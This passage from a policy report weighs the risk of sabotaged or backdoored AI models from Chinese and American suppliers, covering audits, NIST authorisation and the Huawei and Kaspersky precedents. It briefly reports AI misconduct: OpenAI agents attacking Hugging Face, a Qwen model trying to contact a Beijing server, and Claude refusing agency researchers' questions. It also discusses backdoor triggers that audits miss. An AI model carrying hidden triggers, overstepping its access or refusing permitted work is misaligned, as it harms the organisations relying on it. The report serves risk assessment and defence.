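An American supplier that sabotaged its model could face severe consequences. A court can order it to hand over training records, and prosecutors can question its staff. Cohere had no such powers over Alibaba when it tried to explain why a Qwen model had attempted to contact a server in Beijing. But somebody has to suspect sabotage first. If the American model left the ownership check out of the merchants' receipts page, the company would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake, fix it and never consider suing.

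Providers also change their models for legitimate reasons. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 after a government suspension, it announced that an older model, Opus 4.8, would take over some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE (2026). An audit of Fable 5's code from early June would no longer have described everything a customer received. Anthropic disclosed this change, but a customer would struggle to detect an undisclosed one. The payments company could send the same few hundred test requests every week and compare the answers. That would probably reveal a large drop in quality, but not a change that affected only a few unusual requests. A contract can require notice of changes, but the company would still have to take the provider's word that it had made none.

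Some customers can get a closed model that stays fixed. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work. Once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. An update means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement first. They give the new model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. So even a customer as powerful as the Pentagon relies on a kind of test that tends to miss rare triggers.

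The arrangements available to a US company differ as follows.

| What the buyer can do | Chinese open-weight model, self-hosted | American closed model on the developer's servers | American closed model on the buyer's systems | American open-weight model, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the weights | Yes | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Keep the version it tested | Yes | Only with the developer's cooperation | Yes, while the contract lasts | Yes |
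| Keep its prompts from the developer | Yes | No | Yes, if set up like Claude Gov | Yes |
| Seek the developer's records through a US court | Rarely practical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claim damages under a contract | No | Yes, usually up to a cap | Yes, usually up to a cap | Not for a free download |

An American open-weight model offers inspection together with some accountability, which is a good reason to consider one wherever a small model will do.

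### Losing access

Several events in 2026 exposed weaknesses in closed American models, mostly in their availability. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect immediately, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for all customers.

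The government worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and kept its other models available. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Nobody had accused Anthropic of sabotage, but its customers lost their best model for more than two weeks without warning. Better identity checks would not have fully protected an American company, because the order also covered any foreign programmers it employed.

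A supplier can also choose to withdraw a model. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that its contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership, and that it doubted SpaceX would respect its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken earlier contracts. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since it sells a rival coding tool, Codex. In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), IDC expects the decision to strengthen Codex.

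Cursor got 76 days' notice, the maximum under the contract, and IDC reports that developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts. The contract was followed, but it protected OpenAI. Moonshot could not have withdrawn the Kimi weights that Cursor had already built into Composer 2. It could have refused to publish the next version, just as OpenAI said it would not provide future models to Cursor.

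The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a reliability failure, since there is no sign that OpenAI intended it. An American supplier can be fully accountable and still lose control of its agents. The closed American model's refusal to help Hugging Face investigate was another availability problem.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Only one of these disputes involved a charge of possible sabotage, which the American government made against an American company. Anthropic would not remove contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Between 27 February and 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. An official warned in a memo that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which could contain backdoors, and that Anthropic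 might disable or alter the model during a war.

The Pentagon dropped part of this argument after Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach deployed models. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Any developer could technically do this, and the Pentagon's tests might miss it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted on 27 August that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only difference left was that officials did not trust Anthropic. The court found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of sabotage and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

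A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, when it upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The California case concerned a law about sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the Washington court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority held that this law does not require malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

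The evidence before the appeals court mostly concerned reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that officials feared a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly defends the Pentagon, arguing that a critical supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. These concerns are a sound reason to choose another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer likewise said at the appeal hearing that a government that doesn't trust a model can stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

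On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as binding. If the payments company did work for the Pentagon, officials could tell it to remove Claude from that work, so a domestic model would not free the company from the legal risk it faces with Chinese models.

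The dispute shows how unstable trust in a supplier can be, though it is almost no evidence that American developers sabotage their models. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records contain no supply chain concern about the company before March 2026. Officials began to describe Anthropic as hostile even though its model had not changed.

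### Buyers for whom both suppliers are foreign

A bank in Brazil is less able to hold either developer accountable. It can sign a contract with an American developer, but the June order cut off foreign customers regardless of their contracts, and a Brazilian court could not have reversed it. The bank has no more power over a Chinese developer, but it has its own copy of the Chinese model's weights, which neither government can disable remotely.

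If the bank thinks American and Chinese sabotage are about equally unlikely, inspection can decide which model to trust. With the detection powers assumed earlier, the open-weight model would carry about half the remaining risk of the closed one. A bank in Japan, an American ally, may think Chinese sabotage is several times more likely, and an audit with a 50% chance of detecting sabotage would not make up that difference. Still, not all allied governments avoid Chinese models. Japan's, for example, has funded models built on DeepSeek and Qwen.

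Chinese officials have similar suspicions of American technology. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied building. That complaint concerned hardware, but a Chinese buyer would have at least as much reason to distrust a closed American model. In his reply, Amodei describes the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable authoritarian threat and calls for measures to keep China behind. A buyer in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's interests oppose its own, just as an American buyer might conclude the same about a developer under Chinese state influence.

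A buyer in a third country doesn't have to depend on one supplier. The Brazilian bank could use a closed American model for its hardest work and keep an audited open-weight model ready in case it lost access. The bank would have to download the weights and test them on its own tasks beforehand, because an order like the one in June could take effect the same day.

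## How does an organisation formally accept a risk it cannot measure?

Nobody can give the payments company's manager a reliable probability of sabotage for any supplier's model, but someone still has to approve or reject the one the company prefers. American federal agencies make such decisions through a written procedure in which a named senior official accepts the remaining risk for the whole organisation by granting an "authority to operate". Companies can use the same procedure. It works well for limiting what a suspect model may do and for making one person accountable, but poorly for determining whether the model contains a backdoor.

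### The federal procedure

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) divides the work into seven steps. Federal agencies have to follow them, and companies may. An agency that wanted to run a downloaded model would proceed like this:

1. **Prepare.** The agency assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it will tolerate.
2. **Categorise.** Staff rate the system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm that would follow if its information leaked, changed or became unavailable.
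3. **Select.** They choose security measures, or "controls", from a standard catalogue and adapt them to the system. A firewall rule that blocks outbound connections is one example.
4. **Implement.** Engineers put the controls in place.
5. **Assess.** Assessors test whether the controls work as intended and report any deficiencies.
6. **Authorise.** A senior manager, the authorizing official, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
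7. **Monitor.** Staff watch for changes in the system and its surroundings, and the official reconsiders the decision when the risk changes.

The official bases the decision on the security plan, the assessors' report, a plan of corrective actions and an executive summary. The person responsible for the system may attach a rebuttal to the assessors' report but may not alter their findings. The plan of corrective actions, which NIST calls a plan of action and milestones, lists the deficiencies the agency intends to fix, with tasks, resources and completion dates.

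The official can then authorise the system or refuse. Every authorisation comes with terms and conditions, so conditional approval is not a separate category. The official might limit the number of users, switch off some functions or require extra logging. An authorisation normally has an expiry date, which the official can change at any time. The official can rescind the authorisation if the people running the system break its terms. If the official refuses authorisation, a new system stays off and an existing one has to stop.

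Only the authorizing official can accept the risk, though a deputy can analyse it and outside contractors can carry out every other step. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, this official is the chief information officer. NIST expects the official to consider possible harm to individuals, other organisations and the country as well as to the agency. If the law bans a product, the official cannot approve its use, even if willing to accept the risks.

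Companies usually use a less formal process. Those that follow ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard on information security risk, assign each risk a "risk owner", who has the authority to manage it and is accountable for it. They typically record the risk, its owner and the chosen response in a risk register. The owner can accept the risk that remains after that response if it falls within the company's risk appetite, the amount of risk its leaders have said they will take.

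Leaders often state their appetite for risk in money or probabilities, which doesn't help when nobody knows the probability. The payments company's board could instead name outcomes it refuses to risk. For example, it might decide that no foreign model's output may move customers' money without an independent check. An internal auditor can find out whether the company follows that rule without estimating the chance of sabotage.

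### Questions about the supplier

The framework's assessors can test whether the firewall blocks connections from the model's server. No such test can reveal what the developer intended, so NIST has separate guidance on suppliers. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) lists facts that an agency should collect, including who has invested in the supplier, whether it has contracts with foreign governments, whether its leaders have served in a foreign government or army, and whether it has hired from foreign security services. The agency should also consider how heavily it would rely on the product and what alternatives exist.

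The answers help compare a Chinese developer with an American one, but they are much less useful for comparing Chinese developers with each other. If most leading Chinese developers have state investors, finding a state investor in one company hardly changes the chance that it planted a backdoor.

Boyens and colleagues also note that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and NIST define risk differently. They read the act as covering only risks from an adversary with both the intent and the ability to do harm, whereas NIST's definition includes accidents. (The appeals court in the Anthropic case has since held that the act does not require malice.) NIST's definition suits AI models better because it lets an official act on insecure code without having to decide whether the developer meant to cause it.

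Evidence from the supplier is scarcer for a downloaded model than for most products. According to NIST, whether the risk from an outside supplier is acceptable depends on how much control the buyer has over the supplier and what evidence the supplier provides. Without a contract, the payments company has no control over Moonshot and cannot demand evidence from it. Renting the model from an American cloud company may not provide that evidence either. Just Security reports that Microsoft's documentation states that models Microsoft does not sell directly, which include the open-weight Chinese ones, have "not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves customers to evaluate their risk and safety.

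### Guidance written for AI

NIST is adapting its catalogue of controls to AI by writing "overlays", each a complete set of controls tailored to one kind of system. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

Progress has been slow. NIST aimed to issue its first draft for public comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of an overview and of the overlay for predictive AI (models that classify or forecast rather than write text). In late May, the publications page of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025) still listed only an earlier taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and no overlay.

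A finished overlay for generative AI would help the manager choose controls for her server, but she would still not know whether someone had sabotaged the weights. Just Security is more hopeful about testing standards, which it says could measure the presence of backdoors, among other things. But such a standard could certify only the quality of the audit, and a model with a backdoor could still pass a certified audit if the method missed it.

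### Where the procedure strains

The procedure works best on problems that eventually become visible, whereas a backdoor may never cause a failure that anyone recognises. As an example of a visible problem, Boyens and colleagues describe a company that fears buying counterfeit telecommunications parts. Counterfeits look genuine and pass a quick test, so engineers might install 200 of them before the first one fails, perhaps two years later. Once they start failing, the company can count the failures. It can also compare the costs of its options: $80,000 for better purchasing and testing, $100,000 for a sturdier design, or about $1 million to adapt the system to a newer part.

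The plan of corrective actions is for deficiencies that assessors can describe and engineers can fix, so assessors who found no backdoor have nothing to list. If the official accepts a possible backdoor as residual risk, NIST does not require an entry in the plan, and the risk is no longer among the problems that managers follow up.

The manager can avoid this by listing the gaps in the audit. For example, she could record the specific deficiency that the auditors did not test for triggers based on dates. The task to fix it would be to run a date-trigger scan once researchers have one that works on a model of this size. Nobody can give that task a completion date, but she could set a date for checking whether such a scan exists.

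Scoring is harder to fix. Boyens and colleagues provide a form that multiplies the impact of an event by its likelihood, preferably using historical data. Their example is a fictitious computer maker that buys circuit boards from five suppliers in one country, where a new government taxes exports of electronic components. The form lists a loss of $40 million and a likelihood of 10% a year, for an exposure of $4 million, but doesn't explain where the 10% comes from. After countermeasures, the likelihood is still 10%, but its label has changed from "moderate" to "low". The stated limit is at most a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million. Taken literally, the risk met that limit before the countermeasures, although the form rates it "high".

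The case is only a teaching example, and an analyst could at least look up how often governments impose new export taxes, whereas no comparable record exists for sabotaged weights. An official who has to fill in a "likelihood" field will be tempted to write "low", and a later reader may mistake that guess for a finding.

Giving a range would be more honest. For production code, the earlier estimate of the chance of a backdoor, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20, gives an expected loss of $800 to $800,000 a year, against a benefit of $400,000. The official should see both loss figures before signing.

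Officials also sign for one system at a time, so they can easily overlook how losses add up across systems. NIST warns that a component whose risk is acceptable in one system can become unacceptable as it spreads through an organisation, an industry or a country. It therefore has the authorizing official consult a senior colleague who oversees risk across the agency, but that colleague does not oversee other agencies. NIST also lets an agency save money by accepting another agency's assessment package. If ten agencies relied on the same package, they would all inherit whatever the first audit had missed, and a single backdoor could harm all ten at once. A company can at least use its risk register to list every internal system that uses the same base model, including derivatives sold under other names.

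### An example authorisation

Suppose the payments company wants to use a small Chinese model to summarise announcements from financial regulators. The documents are public, the company hosts the model itself, and no ban applies. The manager prepares the package, and the head of compliance decides. The details below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Summaries of public regulatory documents for 12 compliance staff. Excludes customer data, software security warnings and any decision that nobody checks. |
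| Evidence | The auditors found 17 of 20 planted phrase backdoors and 3 of 20 planted topic backdoors, and none in the model itself. A network test confirmed that the server cannot open outbound connections. Staff compared 100 summaries with the originals and found two minor omissions. |
| Residual risk | The model may contain a backdoor that the audit missed, especially one that responds to a topic. It could then leave out or distort part of a document, and the company could miss a legal deadline. We accept this use on the assumption that a backdoor exists. |
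| Conditions | The model has no tools. The company checks the file hashes each time the model loads. Staff read the original before acting on any deadline or new duty. A model from an unrelated developer summarises one document in ten, and staff investigate differences. |
| Owner | The head of compliance, whose department would pay for a missed deadline |
| Expiry | Twelve months after signature. The model stops unless the owner signs again. |

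The last sentence of the residual risk entry matters most. The head of compliance cannot know whether the model has a backdoor, so she accepts the consequences of one. Under the earlier illustrative figures for summaries, even if the model certainly had a backdoor, the expected loss would be $5,000 a year, far less than the benefit. For production code, the same sentence would mean accepting an expected loss of $16 million a year.

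The $5,000 expected loss is also based on guesses, but the company can test some of them. One is that checks miss half of all sabotaged summaries. The manager could remove an important point from each of ten summaries and see how many omissions the staff notice. If they noticed only one, the expected loss would rise to $9,000, which would not change the decision.

The authorisation also needs a list of events that reopen it before it expires. Most of the events below correspond to NIST's examples, which include new threat information, supply chain changes and a new authorizing official.

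| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes a new version | Keep the old one. The new version needs its own audit and signature. |
| Someone wants to connect a tool or a new source of data | Refuse until the owner has made a new decision. |
| Researchers publish a detection method for a type of trigger that the audit did not cover | Run it on the stored weights within 60 days. |
| Someone documents a backdoor in this model or another from the same developer | Switch to the replacement model that day, then review. |
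| The head of compliance leaves | Her successor reads the package and signs it, or the model stops. |
| A new law or customer contract restricts the model | Lawyers review it within a week. A ban ends the authorisation on the day it takes effect. |

The company's monitoring software can detect a changed file or a new network connection, but not a research paper or a news report about the developer. The authorisation should therefore name a security engineer who searches for these every month and reports to the owner, even when there is nothing new.

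### When a signature means little

An official can easily treat the process as paperwork, although NIST says it is "not about generating additional paperwork". In a template memo from the IRS, the American tax authority, the official declares that the risk from operating an application "is acceptable". The official can complete that sentence with little more than names and a date, without stating what the risk is.

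The owner should therefore write the residual risk entry herself and commit to claims that would not be true of every system. For example, she could write "The audit found 3 of 20 topic backdoors" rather than "residual risk is low and within tolerance", which could describe any product. She should also be able to name a use of the model that she would refuse. If she can't, she has probably not considered what it could do.

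A signature also means less when someone else would bear the loss. If a chief information officer approves a coding assistant, his budget may benefit from the savings, while merchants would bear much of the harm if their receipts leaked. The head of compliance is a better signatory for the summaries because a bad summary would hurt her own department.

Where a loss would fall on several departments, NIST offers joint authorisation, in which several officials accept the risk together. The authorisation remains valid only while they all agree. For the coding assistant, the company could require signatures from the head of engineering and the head of merchant services, whose job depends on keeping merchants. Either could then end the arrangement without persuading the other, though merchants themselves would still have no vote.

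Renewing approval out of habit is especially risky when a model may have a backdoor, because officials can easily mistake a year without trouble for evidence of safety. Some of NIST's cost-saving measures add to the risk. Agencies with good monitoring can replace the expiry date with periodic reviews, and NIST encourages officials to reuse as much old evidence as possible when they renew. That is sensible for a firewall, since monitoring shows whether it still works, but not for a model, since monitoring may not reveal a backdoor until something triggers it.

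The payments company could require at least one new piece of evidence for every renewal, such as the result of a detection method that did not exist a year earlier. It could also repeat the full assessment every third year. NIST requires a full assessment before a system moves to periodic reviews, but not afterwards. Repeating the assessment would cost more, so the company might do so only for uses where a backdoor could do serious damage.

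Even a careful official may renew an authorisation because refusing has become too disruptive. By the second year, staff may rely on the model's summaries every day, and they would lose them immediately if the official refused. NIST's instructions for retiring a system cover wiping storage, updating inventories and notifying users, so the company has to plan separately for what its staff will use next.

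The fictitious computer maker described by Boyens and colleagues shows how a backup plan can fail. It had spread its orders among five suppliers to avoid depending on one, but a single government could tax them all. Some of the new suppliers it approached needed six to 18 months to reach the volume it wanted, while its existing contracts obliged it to keep buying at least 100,000 boards a month. The remedies they recommend include using suppliers in different countries and writing contracts that are cheaper to leave. A company that keeps one Chinese model as a backup for another makes the same mistake, because one ban or one loss of confidence could rule out both.

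The payments company's backup should therefore come from a developer in another country, and the company should test it on real work. Once a quarter, staff could switch off the Chinese model for a day, send that day's documents to the American one, and record how long the change took, which prompts failed and whether the summaries were good enough. The head of compliance can refuse to renew without disrupting her own department if the switch takes a morning. If it takes three months, she should know that before she signs, and the company should shorten it before using the model for anything else.

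## What happened when governments faced the same problem with Huawei and Kaspersky?

Long before anyone published a capable language model, governments had to decide whether to use foreign technology that experts could examine but not declare safe. Britain inspected equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei for about a decade before banning it from 5G mobile networks in July 2020. The United States ordered its agencies to remove the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2017 and banned sales of the software in 2024. Neither government publicly showed that the supplier had planted a backdoor.

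### What Britain's inspectors found

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, came to direct its work. The staff, about 40 people by 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 a board of officials, phone companies and Huawei executives oversaw the centre and reported on it every year.

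The inspectors could read Huawei's source code and question its engineers, and the NCSC could press Huawei to fix flaws. The payments company could not hope for an audit this good. At first the results were reassuring. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the arrangement had "sufficiently mitigated" any risks to national security.

Confidence fell when the inspectors tried to confirm that the code they were reading matched the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, and a "build" process turns it into the machine instructions that customers install. An inspector can check the match by building the product herself and comparing the result with the supplier's version. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes how this check failed for products from four groups because Huawei could not repeat its own builds. Huawei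 had also been sending the centre only part of its source code. When it delivered the code again, every package was larger. The board now offered "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks.

A year later the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported no material progress. During 2018 the centre had told phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, some of which it had already reported in earlier versions. By the end of 2019 the inspectors had matched eight builds to their source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). But a match proves only that they inspected the right code, which may still be insecure. In 2019 they also found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem.

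The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) claimed that the 2019 report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, but the board's statement covered only the defects that the inspectors had found, and the board gave only limited assurance about everything else. Poor engineering also makes sabotage harder to rule out, because one deliberate mistake could look like any of several hundred accidental ones.

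### Admitted in January, banned in July

British officials restricted Huawei without needing proof of sabotage. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, said "We've never 'trusted' Huawei", according to Express & Star's *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say* (2020). NCSC (2020) classed the company as a high-risk vendor because Chinese law could compel it to harm Britain, the Chinese state carried out cyberattacks on British interests, and Huawei's engineering was poor. The NCSC also cited Huawei's large share of the British market and the American sanctions that threatened its supplies.

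In January 2020 the UK government decided to let phone companies use Huawei equipment within limits. They had to keep it out of the network core, which identifies users and directs their traffic. In the access network, which includes the phone masts, Huawei could supply at most 35% of the equipment. The NCSC also advised against using Huawei equipment in sensitive government networks or near certain important sites, and against having two high-risk vendors in one network.

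The cap was a compromise between two risks. Only Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei were major suppliers of mobile access equipment in Britain, so excluding Huawei would have left every national network dependent on the other two. But the NCSC thought that without a limit, Britain could become dependent on Huawei within three years.

The compromise lasted less than six months. In May the United States extended its sanctions to stop manufacturers anywhere from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC explained that this undermined the British inspections in two ways. The evaluation centre legally belonged to Huawei, so the sanctions could prevent it from receiving the designs and software it was supposed to inspect. Huawei would also have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, or build them with new tools that nobody outside the company had tested. The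 NCSC judged that it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in such equipment.

The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) attributed the ban to a lower chance of being able to inspect Huawei's future products. Inspectors had not found a backdoor between January and July 2020. Phone companies could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020, and had to remove what they already owned by the end of 2027.

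The technical reason may not be the whole explanation, since the United States had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei. But that pressure was also a technical problem. The NCSC expected the United States to keep changing the sanctions until they worked, so any solution Huawei found might not last.

The NCSC treated old and new equipment differently. It was willing to keep managing the risk from equipment Huawei had made before the sanctions, including 5G equipment. It thought removing all Huawei equipment quickly would be far more dangerous than keeping it, because phone companies would have little capacity left to defend against other attacks. Ministers still ordered the removal of existing 5G equipment, but allowed more than seven years for it. They gave fibre broadband companies up to two years to stop buying from Huawei, because an immediate ban would have left those companies with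 one established supplier.

Inspection continued after the ban. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that the centre had moved to a separate company and that Huawei had made progress on individual faults but had not improved overall. The government later closed the oversight committee, although Huawei equipment remained in use, according to TelcoTitans' *All National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) articles*.

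### Why the United States turned down Kaspersky's offer

On 13 September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 30 days to find any Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin. The department pointed out that antivirus software has very broad access to a computer's files. It was also concerned about ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and about Russian laws that could force the company to help. The department said the Russian government might exploit the software with or without Kaspersky's cooperation.

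In October Kaspersky offered to let independent experts review its source code. It later opened centres where governments could inspect the code, and moved some data processing to Switzerland. The department confirmed its directive in December 2017, and Congress passed a law that banned the software on federal systems from October 2018.

A code review could not have answered the government's main objections. Antivirus software constantly downloads new rules for recognising malware, and a review can't cover updates that arrive after it ends. The software can also upload suspicious files to the company for analysis, which helps it catch new malware but could also be used to steal documents. Kaspersky confirmed in 2017 that its software had once copied secret American hacking tools from a user's computer. The company said that the software had detected the tools as malware and that its chief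 executive had ordered the files deleted. If that is true, the software had worked as intended, and a reviewer would have found no flaw.

Kaspersky sued, arguing among other things that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge dismissed its cases in May 2018, and the appeals court in Washington agreed in November. The appeals court held that Congress was protecting government systems from a possible Russian attack and did not need to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. Eight years later, the same court took a similar view of malice in the Anthropic case, under a different law.

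In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the ban to private customers. Kaspersky could not make new sales in the United States after 20 July or send updates after 29 September. The department rejected the company's proposed safeguards and concluded that only a ban would be enough. It cited Russian jurisdiction over the company, the software's access to customers' data, and Kaspersky's ability to install malicious software or withhold updates. It also worried that other companies had built Kaspersky's code into their own products, whose users might not know it was there.

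Kaspersky's departure from the American market showed that a supplier can replace its software on customers' machines, and so could also install something harmful. In September 2024, many Americans found that their Kaspersky software had removed itself and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had arranged the switch to keep them protected, but some customers said they had received no clear warning.

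### What removal cost

Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, estimated in the House of Commons' *UK Telecommunications* (2020) that Britain's two decisions that year to restrict Huawei would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The January decision to cap Huawei's share of networks accounted for one year of the delay and up to £1 billion. Stopping new purchases added another year and up to £500 million, and removing existing equipment added hundreds of millions more. Even the cap was expensive, because some phone companies had already built more than the permitted 35% of their networks with Huawei equipment.

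The United States asked smaller phone companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese manufacturer, ZTE, and promised to reimburse them. In September 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) estimated the cost at about $1.8 billion. That December, Congress provided $1.9 billion and made more companies eligible. By July 2022 the FCC's estimate had risen to $4.98 billion, so it could initially pay only about 40% of the costs it had approved, and many companies could not afford to finish the work. Congress supplied the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024. In the meantime, some of the equipment that the government considered a threat stayed in use.

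DoorDash's estimate of six months at most suggests that the payments company could replace a model much more cheaply than a phone company can replace thousands of masts. This makes it easier to try a model and abandon it later, although the payments company would still have to check any code the model had written.

### What the decisions rested on

The governments gave several kinds of reason, which apply to a downloaded model to very different degrees.

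| Decision | Planted flaw shown publicly | Poor engineering | Exposure to a foreign state | Future supply and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain limits Huawei, January 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | A concern |
| Britain bans Huawei from 5G, July 2020 | No | Yes, and likely to get worse | Yes | The stated reason for the change |
| US agencies remove Kaspersky, 2017 | No | Not a main reason | The main reason, together with the software's access | A way for Russia to exploit the software |
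| US bans Kaspersky sales, 2024 | No | Not a main reason | The main reason, together with the software's access | Kaspersky could send malicious updates or withhold useful ones |

Chinese AI developers are also exposed to a foreign state, but that exposure does harm only if the state can act on the product, so the table is not by itself a reason to reject every Chinese model. The Russian government could have ordered Kaspersky to search customers' computers on any day the software was running. The Chinese government can order Moonshot to change its next model, but neither the government nor Moonshot can change a file already on the payments company's server. Any sabotage has to be in the weights before the download, when the developer may not know who will use them or for what.

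Kaspersky's software is therefore a good comparison for DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to China and which DeepSeek can update. It is a poor comparison for a self-hosted model, but an adopter who installs every new version as soon as it appears gives DeepSeek something like Kaspersky's update channel, with deliveries every few months instead of several times a day. The NCSC's treatment of old and new equipment supports the condition in the earlier example authorisation that each new version needs its own audit.

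In another respect, Britain had the easier problem, because its inspectors could read Huawei's source code. They found hundreds of faults, and could explain what was wrong with a particular piece of code and ask Huawei to rewrite it. An auditor cannot read weights in this way. A decade of inspecting readable code, with Huawei's cooperation, gave Britain only limited assurance, so a few weeks of testing weights should not give the manager more confidence than that.

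The comparison favours models in one respect, though. The inspectors spent years trying to establish that the code they had read was the code in use, and in 2019 they had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four phone companies. A hash check can confirm in seconds that a downloaded model is the same file that was audited, but it does not show how the developer made the file. Nobody can repeat the training to check that without the training data and a full record of the process.

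Models are also much harder to track than telecommunications equipment. When the NCSC found that some Huawei equipment relied on an outdated operating system, phone companies could count the affected circuit boards, and by December 2019 they had updated or replaced 17% of them. Nobody could count all the products that use a Chinese model, because companies can sell derivatives without naming the base model, as Anysphere did with Composer 2. The Commerce Department had the same worry about products containing Kaspersky's code. But those products usually needed a licence, so Kaspersky knew who its partners were, whereas Moonshot has no list of the people who downloaded Kimi.

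This would make Britain's 35% cap hard for another government to copy. A regulator could not tell whether Chinese models wrote 20% or 50% of the code at the country's banks unless the banks traced the origin of every model they used, including those inside products they had bought.

A cap would also do little for the payments company on its own. If the company let the Chinese model write only 35% of its production code, the expected loss in the earlier example would fall from $80,000 a year to about $28,000, but the benefit would fall in the same proportion, from $400,000 to about $140,000. One flawed page could still expose every merchant's receipts. Britain's cap made more sense because it was partly meant to limit how much of a network could fail at once, which a cap does.

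The most useful part of the British policy for the company to copy is keeping Huawei out of the core. The NCSC published a list of the functions where it could not manage the risk from a high-risk vendor at all, rather than trying to calculate how likely sabotage was in each piece of equipment. The payments company could write a similar list, with the code that moves merchants' money at the top, and keep the Chinese model away from everything on it, whatever the audit found.

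## What have governments decided about Chinese models, and what else could they do?

In October 2026 the American government published an order against DeepSeek that resembles its 2017 action against Kaspersky. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. The government was deciding as a buyer, like the payments company's manager. It is harder to decide whether the government should also restrict private use.

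### The orders against DeepSeek

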